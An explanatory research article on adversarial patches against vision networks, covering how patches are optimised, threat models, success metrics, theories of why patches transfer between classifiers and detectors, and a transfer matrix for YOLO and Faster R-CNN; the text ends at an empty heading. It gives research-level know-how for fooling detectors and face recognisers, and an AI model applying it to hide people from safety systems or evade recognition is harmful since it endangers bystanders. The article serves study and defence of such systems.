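# Adversarial patches against unknown neural networks: why they transfer, what they cost and how they compare with white-box patches

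## What is an adversarial patch, and what can its maker know about the target?

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers one region of an image or an object and makes a neural network give a wrong output. It can be pasted into a digital photo, or printed on a sticker, poster or T-shirt and placed in front of a camera. A computer program creates the pattern by optimising its pixels against one or more networks.

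The adversarial patch in its present form dates from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labelled the researchers' photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Other researchers had built related objects earlier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists among the first physical attacks a pair of printed eyeglass frames that made a face recogniser miss the wearer or mistake them for somebody else. The frames were tailored to one attacker's face and one orientation, whereas the sticker was a universal patch, meaning one pattern for many images, and its maker did not need to know the scene in advance.

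Brown and colleagues also ran a test that most later work on unknown networks builds on. They optimised one patch on five classifiers and tested it on the same five, and they optimised another on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth that they had not used in the optimisation. As a control, they used a photo of a real toaster. They placed each pattern at random positions in 400 test images, at each of several sizes, and both kinds of patch did far better than the photo. The fifth classifier would now usually be called the target network, the one an attacker wants to fool. The other four would be called surrogate networks, which the attacker holds and optimises on in the target's place. The banana demonstration was an easier case because VGG16 was one of the networks used to optimise that sticker. When the group tried the patch on a third-party phone app, it had some effect, but only if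 it filled a large part of the picture.

### What vision networks output

An image classifier takes a whole image and outputs one score for each of its classes. The scores are usually scaled to add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's decision.

An object detector finds objects as well as naming them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual output as a long list of candidate boxes, each with coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class. The software multiplies objectness by the class score to get a confidence, discards boxes below a threshold, and then removes near-duplicates (non-maximum suppression). Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify their contents, while one-stage detectors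 such as the YOLO family do both at once.

Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because a patch has to suppress many candidate boxes at once. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of these boxes may overlap one person. If a patch suppresses only the best box, non-maximum suppression keeps another. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found in *DPATCH* that the toaster patch did not affect Faster R-CNN, which they say classifies about 20,000 regions per image.

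A face recogniser typically turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list stored for a known person. If the two are similar enough, the system reports a match. A patch on a hat or glasses can reduce the similarity to the wearer's own stored list, to evade recognition, or increase the similarity to another person's, to impersonate them.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

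Most of the experiments use two families of architecture. An architecture is the design of a network, meaning its layers and how they connect. The weights are the numbers learned during training.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a texture, and later layers combine these responses over wider and wider areas. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) cites evidence that CNNs rely mainly on texture and less on overall shape.

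A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into a grid of square tiles and uses an operation called attention to compute how much each tile should contribute to the representation of every other tile. A disturbance in one tile can therefore affect all the others from the start. (Transformer papers also call the tiles "patches", but these are unrelated to adversarial patches.) The grid can also make the attack harder. According to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), earlier adversarial patches for ViTs had to line up exactly with the tiles, and a shift of a single pixel could sharply reduce their success.

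### The objective, and one step of the optimisation

Let $x$ be an image, $p$ the patch, $l$ a position and $t$ a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. An operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it in. Inside a mask $M$, which is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, the patch replaces the image; outside it nothing changes:

$$A(p,x,l,t) = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot t(p)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Now write $f$ for the network and $J$ for a loss, a number that grows as the output moves towards the error the attacker wants. The patch to look for is the one with the highest expected loss over images, transformations and positions:

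$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\big[\,J(f(A(p,x,l,t)))\,\big]$$

Brown and colleagues used a targeted attack, in which $J$ was the log-probability of a chosen class, "toaster". An untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong answer, maximises the network's ordinary training loss for the correct class. Attacks on detectors usually aim to make an object vanish. Wu and colleagues minimise the sum of $\max(S_i+1,\,0)^2$ over all candidate boxes, where $S_i$ is the objectness score of box $i$ and a positive score counts as a detection. Once a score falls below −1 its term is zero, so boxes that are already suppressed no longer influence the optimisation of the patch.

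The optimisation starts from random noise or a plain colour and repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. The program draws a batch of training images and, for each, a random position, size, angle and brightness.
2. It pastes the transformed patch into every image.
3. It runs the images through the network and computes the loss.
4. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient: for each pixel of the patch, how much the loss would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. Ordinary training computes such gradients in order to change the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and only the patch changes.
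5. It averages the gradients over the batch and moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the values within the valid range.

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.500, the averaged gradient for that value is 0.8 and the step size is 0.01. The step raises the value to 0.508. That change alone has almost no effect, but the same step changes all 112,500 colour values in a patch of 250 by 150 pixels, the size Wu and colleagues used.

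The random draw in the first step keeps a patch effective when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique as expectation over transformation (EOT). Earlier adversarial images often lost their effect after a small change of angle or light, because they had been optimised for one exact arrangement of pixels. With EOT, every optimisation step uses fresh transformations and passes the gradient back through them. This is easy for rotating or rescaling a flat image, since each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. Athalye and colleagues also treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as a transformation. Using full access to a classifier, they designed and 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern made it output "rifle" in 82 of 100 photos from varied viewpoints and "turtle" in only 2.

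EOT covers only the conditions that the patch's maker thought to simulate, and Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. The common practice of simulating a patch by warping it digitally and pasting it into a picture can also be misleading. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared this method with photographs of printed patches on seven objects. At less than a metre and at angles of 45 degrees or more, the simulation predicted success in 60% of views, but the printed patch succeeded in only 0.2%.

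### How a patch differs from faint noise

An adversarial patch changes few pixels of an image, but it can change them by any amount, and anybody can see it. Most research on adversarial examples instead concerns a faint disturbance $\delta$ spread over the whole image, with a limit $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ on its size so that people do not notice it.

To add noise to every pixel, an attacker generally needs access to the image file or the data stream behind the camera, whereas a patch can be placed in front of the camera. The drawback is the area a patch has to cover, which depends on the task. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fooled a classifier on most 32-by-32 images by changing a single pixel, but it made a separate change for each image and accepted any wrong label. A universal patch that has to produce one chosen label on an unfamiliar network must cover much more of the picture.

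Results about noise also do not always hold for patches. In *Patch-Fool* (2022), a small ViT had 18.7% higher accuracy than ResNet-50, a comparable CNN, under very faint noise, but ViTs were more vulnerable than CNNs when the attack was concentrated on individual tiles. Claims that a patch attack transfers well, or that a network resists it, therefore need evidence from tests with patches.

### What the attacker may know

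The fourth step of the optimisation needs the network's weights. How an attacker gets round that depends on what else is available.

| What the attacker has | Usual name | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and trained weights | White-box | Exact gradients through the target |
| Architecture, but not the weights | Grey-box | A surrogate of the same design with different weights |
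| The training data, or similar data | Grey-box | A surrogate trained on the same kind of images |
| Confidence scores for images sent to the target | Black-box: score-based query attack | Small changes to the patch, guided by changes in the score |
| Final decisions only | Black-box: hard-label query attack | The same search with much coarser feedback |
| No contact with the target | Black-box: transfer attack | A patch made entirely on surrogates |

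An attacker can fit more than one row, for example by knowing the training data and also being able to send images. Several attacks use surrogates and queries together. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes an attacker's knowledge in terms of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, and warns that "zero knowledge" needs qualifying. Somebody who wants to hide a pedestrian from a car already knows that the target takes camera images and looks for people. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues expect a real attacker to have something between zero and full knowledge.

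*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed classification, sorting 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what each one assumes. Some assume that the attacker sees scores for every class, and others that the attacker sees only the label, as with a face recognition service that answers "match" or "mismatch". Many commercial services return scores for a few top classes, but only one of the attacks was designed for that case. The survey also classifies attacks by how far the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data. Among attacks that never query the target, researchers had most often assumed complete overlap. Many experiments on an "unknown" network therefore give the attacker considerable knowledge, because the surrogate learned from the same images as the target.

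The word "black-box" obscures many of these differences because papers define it differently. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) applies it to both transfer and query attacks, and *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) divides black-box attacks into transfer, score-based and decision-based (hard-label) attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic-sign patches, defines them as attacks on a surrogate, while NIST's section on black-box evasion covers only queries and deals with transfer under a separate heading. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) first defines black-box attacks by query access to the target, but then includes transfer attacks. In the founding paper, Brown and colleagues called their test on the fifth classifier a black-box attack, but *PatchCleanser* (2021) classes their work as white-box and reserves "black-box" for a patch attack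 that uses reinforcement learning.

Even among transfer attacks, the term "black-box" covers both easy and hard cases. Wu and colleagues count a patch as black-box whenever the target's parameters differ from the surrogate's, which includes the same architecture trained a second time. Two such networks differ far less than a YOLO detector and Faster R-CNN do, so a success rate for "black-box patches" means little unless the reader knows how much the target differed from the surrogate.

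### How researchers measure the damage

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the patch causes the intended error. Careful studies leave out images that the network already gets wrong, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) does. If a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and the patch makes it fail on 600 of those 800, the rate is 75%. Yuan and Zhang instead subtract the error rate without the patch from the error rate with it. If a detector misses a sign in 70% of views with the patch and in 20% without it, they attribute 50 percentage points to the patch.

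The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision summarises the trade-off between them for one class, and mAP is its mean over all classes. A predicted box usually counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. The mAP drop is the score without the patch minus the score with it. When Wu and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv2 on finding people, it scored 63.6 without a patch and 10.7 with a patch optimised on YOLOv2 itself, a drop of 52.9 points.

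A large drop in mAP does not necessarily mean that the detector missed anyone. Cao and colleagues show images in which the patch split one accurate box into several inaccurate ones. The mAP fell almost to zero, although the detector still marked every person and a car would still have braked. They propose counting an attack as successful only if no predicted box touches the person at all. Published drops in mAP, and success rates that use the same overlap rule as mAP, may therefore overstate the danger.

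Part of any drop in detection performance also comes from covering the object. Researchers can measure that part with a control patch, a grey, black or random pattern of the same size. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, reported a success rate of 49.3% for an optimised patch on one ship detector and 10.5% for random noise. A control's colour can also affect the result. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found that all 28 of their detectors were particularly sensitive to mid-grey, and suspect this is because training images are commonly padded with that shade.

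Retained effect is the damage a black-box patch does to a target, divided by the damage a white-box patch does to the same target. Wu and colleagues also tried a patch optimised on R50-C4, a version of Faster R-CNN, on YOLOv2. The score fell from 63.6 to 37.9, a drop of 25.7 points against 52.9 for YOLOv2's own patch, so the retained effect was 0.49. But a plain grey patch had already brought the score down to 48.0. Relative to that baseline, the transferred patch did 10.1 points of damage and the white-box patch 37.3, which gives a retained effect of only 0.27. The ratio can also exceed 1, because a white-box patch is only the best that one particular optimisation found. For example, the YOLOv2 patch cut R50-C4's score to 21.1, while the patch optimised on R50-C4 itself cut it only to 24.5.

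## Why can a patch fool a network its maker never saw?

A patch made on a surrogate can fool the target if the two networks respond to it in similar ways. Researchers have proposed several reasons why separately trained networks might respond alike. Their gradients may partly agree because they learned the same features from similar data. Many networks also rely on local texture, which a patch can easily supply. A strongly coloured patch may also influence the output more than the real object in the picture does. These explanations are compatible, but most of the experiments behind them used faint noise over the whole image, and only a few used patches.

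### An example with two very small networks

In a simplified example, two networks each take only four numbers as input, such as the brightness of four pixels. Each network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A higher score brings the network closer to the error the attacker wants. The surrogate's weights are (3, −2, 1, 0.5) and the target's are (2, −1, −1, 1). The attacker may raise or lower each input by $e$.

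On the surrogate, the best attack raises the first, third and fourth inputs and lowers the second, which has a negative weight. This adds $6.5e$ to the surrogate's score. The same change adds less to the target's score:

$$2e + e - e + e = 3e$$

The attacker raises the third input because its weight is positive in the surrogate, but this weakens the attack because the weight is negative in the target. An attacker who knew the target's weights would lower that input and gain $5e$.

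Suppose the target makes the error once its score rises by more than 2, its margin. At $e = 0.5$, the white-box change adds 2.5 and succeeds, while the transferred change adds 1.5 and fails. At $e = 0.8$, the two changes add 4 and 2.4, so both succeed. A large enough change can therefore make up for imperfect agreement between the networks.

The example also shows a weakness of retained effect as a measure, which is that it depends on how damage is defined. It is 0.6 at any strength if damage is the rise in the score, but if damage is the number of successes, it is 0 at $e = 0.5$ and 1 at $e = 0.8$. When a black-box patch succeeds as often as a white-box patch, the reason may only be that both were much stronger than they needed to be.

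A patch can change pixels more than faint noise can, but it covers only part of the image, so its advantage depends on its area. In *Energy Attack*, for instance, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021) let noise change each colour value by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change twenty times as large. In a linear network with equally large weights everywhere, a patch over 5% of the image could at most match such noise, and a patch over 20% could have up to four times its effect.

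### Gradients that partly agree

Real networks are not linear, but for a small change to an image the gradient plays the part of the weights. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the same image, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. If the attacker takes a step of total length $\varepsilon$ along $g_S$, the target's loss rises by roughly

$$\Delta \ell_T \approx \varepsilon\,\|g_T\|\cos\theta$$

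A white-box attacker follows $g_T$ itself, so that $\cos\theta = 1$. In this approximation the retained effect is simply $\cos\theta$. For the two small networks above it comes to 0.75. (The earlier figure of 0.6 was lower because the limit there applied to each input separately and not to the total length of the step.)

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear approximation of this kind to identify three factors that transfer depends on. Two are in the formula: the size of the target's gradient, which expresses how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and the alignment of the two gradients. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss. A complex surrogate's loss can have many small peaks, and an optimisation may stop at a peak that exists in no other network. The resulting input can fail even against the same type of classifier trained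 on different data. Simpler models usually have smoother losses, and Demontis and colleagues found that they typically made better surrogates.

Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to CNNs, but did not test patches. Their framework allows for an attacker who can alter only one region of an image, but the approximation is less reliable in that case. Only the part of the gradient inside the patch matters, and a universal patch follows the gradient averaged over many images and positions. The changes are also so large that the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the final result.

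Even for noise, the evidence is mixed on whether adversarial examples transfer better when they lie in a flat part of the loss. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks on defended networks, lists results on both sides.

A network's gradient gives only the direction in which its loss rises fastest. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network is vulnerable in many directions and that two networks share a considerable part of them. If so, an attack may succeed on the target even when it does not follow the target's gradient.

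However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) compares which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to under attack, and finds a similarity close to zero between ordinary classifiers. The similarity was consistently positive only between robust classifiers, meaning networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include adversarial examples. Attacks also transferred weakly outside the robust group and more strongly within it, where a standard white-box method transferred about as well as the strongest attack designed for transfer.

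Patches may transfer between ordinary networks that share so little because a patch's larger amplitude lets it push much harder along a small overlap than faint noise can. But the comparison used noise, so it doesn't show how similar two networks' responses to patches are.

### The same features from similar data

Nobody trains networks to have similar gradients, so the similarity needs an explanation. The best-known one is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that images contain patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the correct label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such patterns as readily as ears or a tail. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to find many of the same patterns, and a disturbance that manipulates those patterns will affect both networks.

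Their definitions make this precise for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst disturbance $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

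$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Suppose a faint pattern has a correlation of 0.1 with the label, and permitted noise can shift the pattern's value by 0.5 in either direction. The pattern helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can turn the correlation into −0.4, so that the pattern points to the wrong class.

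To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from adversarial examples. They took small photos from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and chose a different class for each photo. They added faint noise until a standard network output the chosen class, then labelled the photo with that class. The results looked mislabelled to a person, such as a photo of a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these photos still classified unaltered photos with good accuracy, which was possible only if the noise contained patterns that also occur in real photos of the chosen classes.

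The group also ran the opposite experiment, filtering the training photos so that they mainly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on the filtered photos then produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to noise. The results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the filtered photos did not merely encode the original network's weights.

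The theory held up well in early tests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several research groups published commentaries and rebuttals, and that even the sceptics replicated and extended the findings. However, the theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues point to examples that another researcher had constructed without using any predictive feature. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that the two kinds reflect different weaknesses and that tests of robustness should distinguish them. They propose using a group of networks to measure how much a disturbance manipulates non-robust features.

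How far this applies to patches depends on $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes. For faint noise, $\Delta$ contains only changes that people can hardly see, so fur or the shape of an ear counts as a robust feature. A patch can show fur, or a pattern that produces the same response in a network, at full contrast, so it may be able to exploit many features that withstand faint noise. The general argument that networks with shared features have shared weaknesses still applies, but the CIFAR-10 experiments do not show which features a patch exploits.

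The 2025 study *When Robots Obey the Patch* provides some evidence from patches against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. When a surrogate and a target were given the same inputs, a linear formula applied to the surrogate's visual features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's ($R^2 \approx 0.654$). The study infers that a patch which shifts the surrogate's features in a shared direction will tend to shift the target's features in a corresponding one. That is plausible, but the figure measures only how similar the two networks' features are. A direct test would check whether patches transfer less well between networks with less similar features.

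#### A rival account: crowded features

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains transfer through superposition. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions, and activating one slightly activates others. An attack can add up many of these small side effects until they change the output. Under this explanation, the attack need not add a predictive pattern.

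On this account, two networks share weaknesses when they pack their features similarly. Correlations in the training data constrain the packing, so similar data can lead to similar weaknesses. In artificial test settings, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements converged. According to the study, superposition is a sufficient cause of adversarial vulnerability but not a necessary one, so the theory of Ilyas and colleagues may also hold. Both theories predict more transfer between networks trained on similar data, so such transfer alone is not evidence for one over the other.

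#### What adversarially trained networks reveal

If shared features cause transfer, then training that changes the features should change transfer too. Researchers agree that adversarial training affects transfer, but disagree about whether it increases or reduces it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates produced noise that worked on many families of networks. It suggests this is because these surrogates respond to meaningful parts of an object, which other networks also use. By contrast, in one example, an ordinarily trained DenseNet, a type of CNN, responded strongly to the texture of a bird's feathers and to areas of background.

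*RobustBlack* instead found that robust surrogates were a disadvantage against ordinary targets. The weak transfer between robust and ordinary classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also fits this finding better. The disagreement may come partly from how robust the surrogates were. *RobustBlack* notes that one network that earlier work had treated as robust was only slightly robust.

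In *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024) tested patches made on other networks against adversarially trained classifiers. Accuracy fell from 65.4% to 57.7%, but the classifiers output the attacker's chosen class for only 0.7% of images. The group suggests that such classifiers represent the classes differently. If so, a patch can still cause errors, but the pattern that represents "bird house" in an ordinary network does not represent it in an adversarially trained one.

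### Reliance on local texture

The theories so far do not explain why a pattern in a small part of the image is enough to fool a network. One possible reason is that networks rely more on local texture than people do. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) proposed the texture hypothesis, that an object's texture matters more to CNNs than its overall shape. The study suggests that texture alone could in principle be enough for a network to recognise the objects in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photos on which most image classifiers train.

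In a later study, *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes to disrupt their overall configuration while keeping their local features. They concluded that networks lack the human sensitivity to how the parts of a shape fit together.

A study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, published in iScience in September 2026, extends the evidence to more than 200 networks with varied designs and training methods. The news agency dpa-AFX describes it in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. The researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others consisted of many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its outline. No network matched the human pattern of results across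 all conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Networks trained on both images and text came closer to human results overall, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only clue.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still easily recognised a cat or a butterfly, but most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grid" and "chain mail". This resembles the effect of a patch because a local pattern overrode a clear outline. However, the crosses filled the whole object, and nobody had optimised them to fool a network.

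The texture hypothesis is easy to overstate. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, from May 2026, used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When only the outer contour indicated the shape, the answers of five leading networks matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People, whose task was not identical, answered correctly in 87% of trials when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture. These networks therefore relied on texture more than people did, but not more than they relied on shape.

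Researchers also disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026) acknowledges this split in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, but blames the architecture of CNNs and argues that more data will not remove the bias. The cause matters for transfer because two CNNs should share an architectural weakness even if they learned from different images, whereas a transformer trained on the same images as a CNN should share a weakness that comes from the data.

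None of these studies tested adversarial patches. They make it plausible that a small textured area can strongly influence a network, but two networks that both rely on texture could still respond to different textures. A study by Shi and colleagues is more relevant to transfer. They created adversarial noise on six networks trained on three different sets of images, cut the noise into small squares and extracted the most typical patterns. With squares 5 pixels wide, the patterns from different networks resembled each other. As the squares grew to 15 and 28 pixels, the resemblance fell to the level of random images.

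The networks thus shared the fine structure of the noise but not its larger arrangement. If the same holds for patches, a patch's texture should transfer better than its overall design. This may also reconcile the texture hypothesis with *Defense That Attacks*, which attributes poor transfer to a focus on local texture. Very small patterns may affect many networks, while the feathers of a particular bird in a particular place may affect only one.

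### Strong colours and salient patches

Brown and colleagues had a simpler explanation for their toaster sticker. A training photo may show several objects but usually has only one label, so a classifier has to learn which object is most prominent. Optimisation can produce a pattern that is more prominent to the network than any real object.

The last layers of many CNNs make this possible because they average the evidence for each class over a coarse grid of image positions. A small area can therefore outweigh a large one if nothing limits the evidence at a single position. In an invented example, the grid has 49 positions, and a dog fills 20 of them and contributes 3 units of evidence for "dog" at each. The average is 60/49, or about 1.2. A patch covers only 5 positions, but optimisation has raised its evidence for "toaster" to 20 units at each. Its average is 100/49, or about 2.0, so the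 classifier outputs "toaster". A photo of a real toaster the same size as the patch, at 3 units per position, would reach only about 0.3.

Labarbarie and colleagues made the same comparison with real networks. They placed patches at the side of the image, to avoid covering the main object, and tried to make classifiers from six families output a chosen class. Their most transferable patches succeeded in 22.6% of attempts on average. A real object of the chosen class, inserted in place of the patch, succeeded in 1.4%. Being a second object in the picture therefore explains little of the effect. The optimised pattern must provide far more evidence for the class than the object itself does, even in networks that played no part in the optimisation.

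The same experiment suggests that salience matters more for some networks than for others. Labarbarie and colleagues found that CNNs trained with older methods were more vulnerable to every type of patch, which they attribute to these networks being more sensitive to salient patterns. The real objects also succeeded more often on the older CNNs (2.9% of attempts) than on ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN (0.5%). Newer training methods alter and mix the training images more heavily, which appears to make networks less dependent on any one part of an image.

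Salience explains less about why patches fool object detectors than about why they fool classifiers. A classifier's classes compete for a single answer, but a detector can report a person and a toaster in the same picture, so a conspicuous patch does not by itself stop it from detecting the person.

Strong colours and edges may disturb a network even if they represent nothing. Shi and colleagues found that squares of one plain colour resembled the typical noise patterns of some of their networks. Covering the object also helps fool the network, as the plain grey patch on YOLOv2 showed. These effects transfer easily because they do not depend on the surrogate, and researchers who compare patches without a control patch will mistake them for the effects of shared features.

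### Overfitting to the surrogate

A patch can also fail on the target because the optimisation used weaknesses that only the surrogate has. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

In the two small networks, raising the third input added $e$ to the surrogate's score and took $e$ away from the target's. If the attacker had left that input alone, the surrogate's score would have risen by $5.5e$ instead of $6.5e$, but the target's would have risen by $4e$ instead of $3e$. At $e = 0.6$, the target's score would have risen by 2.4, which exceeds the margin of 2, instead of 1.8, which does not. An attacker who sees only the surrogate cannot tell which input to leave alone, even after further optimisation on it. A second surrogate may reveal this if its third weight is negative.

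In images, the inputs that mislead the attacker may be whole regions. Wei and Zhao (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks*, compared the regions that most influenced three CNNs. The three had much in common, but each also responded to areas of its own, some of them in the background. The researchers then searched for parts of each image to blank out while computing the noise, keeping the choices that made the noise work better on other networks. As the search went on, the blanked squares gathered in the background and left the object intact. This suggests that much of what is peculiar to one network lies outside the object. (The "patches" in their title are squares of the image, and the attack adds whole-image noise.)

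Networks can also rely on different parts of the same object. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), two networks correctly classified the same picture of a snake, but ResNet-18, a CNN, responded mainly to its belly, and Swin, a vision transformer, to its head and tail. Noise concentrated on the belly may therefore do little to Swin, which the paper offers as a hypothesis for why transfer fails. The example also weakens the common assumption that the gradients of different networks agree better on the meaningful parts of an image, because the two networks relied on different meaningful parts. *TESSER* (2025) bases a mathematical argument for its attack on that assumption.

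The maker of a patch usually varies its position and the scene behind it, so the patch cannot depend on the background of one photo. It can still overfit to the surrogate's weights. According to Labarbarie and colleagues, this happens when the patch is optimised to raise the score of a chosen class as far as possible, as in the method of Brown and colleagues. The optimisation pushes the image across the nearest boundary between two classes, which may lie elsewhere in another network. It may also push the image's features into a range that no real image produces, where nothing in training makes networks respond similarly.

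Their measurements on actual patches support this explanation. Patches made by Brown and colleagues' method on one ConvNeXt network succeeded in only 1.0% of attempts on another ConvNeXt network. Between different Swin networks, the rate was 6.2%. When the group changed the objective so that the patch made an image's features resemble those of real images of the chosen class, the rates rose to as much as 30.0% and 49.1%, respectively. The surrogates and targets were the same, so the networks already shared weaknesses that patches made with the older objective did not exploit.

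Even with less overfitting, transfer depended on the target's architecture. The Swin patches that reached 49.1% on other Swin networks reached only 8.1% on EfficientNets, a family of CNNs. A better objective can stop a patch from overfitting to one set of weights, but the target still has to respond to the features that the patch imitates.

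## Between which architectures do patches transfer?

Patches usually transfer well between closely related networks and poorly between CNN classifiers and transformers. Transfer between different object detectors varies widely and depends on both the surrogate and the target. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers make a patch on each of several networks and test every patch on all of them.

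### Reading a transfer matrix

The results of such an experiment form a transfer matrix. Each row stands for a surrogate and each column for a target, so the diagonal holds the white-box results. (Some papers swap the rows and columns.) The table below, part of a matrix that Wu and colleagues published in 2019, gives average precision for detecting people, so a lower number means a more effective patch. R50-C4 and R50-FPN are two versions of Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. R50-C4 detects objects from features at a single resolution, while R50-FPN uses several resolutions.

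| Patch made on | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | **24.5** | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | **23.5** | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | **10.7** | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | **17.8** |
| Grey control patch | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |

Scores are directly comparable only within a column, because the detectors start from different levels. The R50-C4 patch lowered YOLOv2 to 37.9 and the R50-FPN patch lowered YOLOv3 to a similar 40.2, but the R50-FPN patch did more damage beyond the effect of covering. A grey patch alone lowered YOLOv2 to 48.0 and YOLOv3 to 65.6, so the R50-C4 patch removed a further 10.1 points and the R50-FPN patch a further 25.4.

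Some recent studies include this correction in the matrix. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compares each target with its own control of the same size. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses random patterns in the same colours as the optimised ones, which also removes the effect of colour.

Wu and colleagues concluded that YOLO patches transfer effectively to Faster R-CNN, but that Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO. The first claim is clear from the matrix, where the YOLOv2 patch did slightly more damage to R50-C4 and R50-FPN than the patches made on those detectors (retained effects of 1.16 and 1.08, measured beyond the grey patch). The second claim is true mainly of the R50-C4 patch, which had a retained effect of 0.27 on YOLOv2 and 0.17 on YOLOv3, while the R50-FPN patch reached 0.68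 and 0.53. The two Faster R-CNN versions share a backbone and a training objective, so a patch's success against YOLO depended heavily on a detail of the surrogate's design.

The group also retrained each detector from scratch, keeping the architecture but changing the weights. The YOLOv2 patch worked at least as well on the retrained YOLOv2 as on the original, lowering the score to 7.5. The YOLOv3 patch lost more than half its effect on the retrained YOLOv3. It lowered the score by 21.4 points more than the grey patch did, compared with 47.8 points on the original. The YOLOv2 patch lowered the retrained YOLOv3's score by 31.8 points more than the grey patch did, so a surrogate with the target's architecture was not always the best choice.

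### The dispute over YOLO and Faster R-CNN

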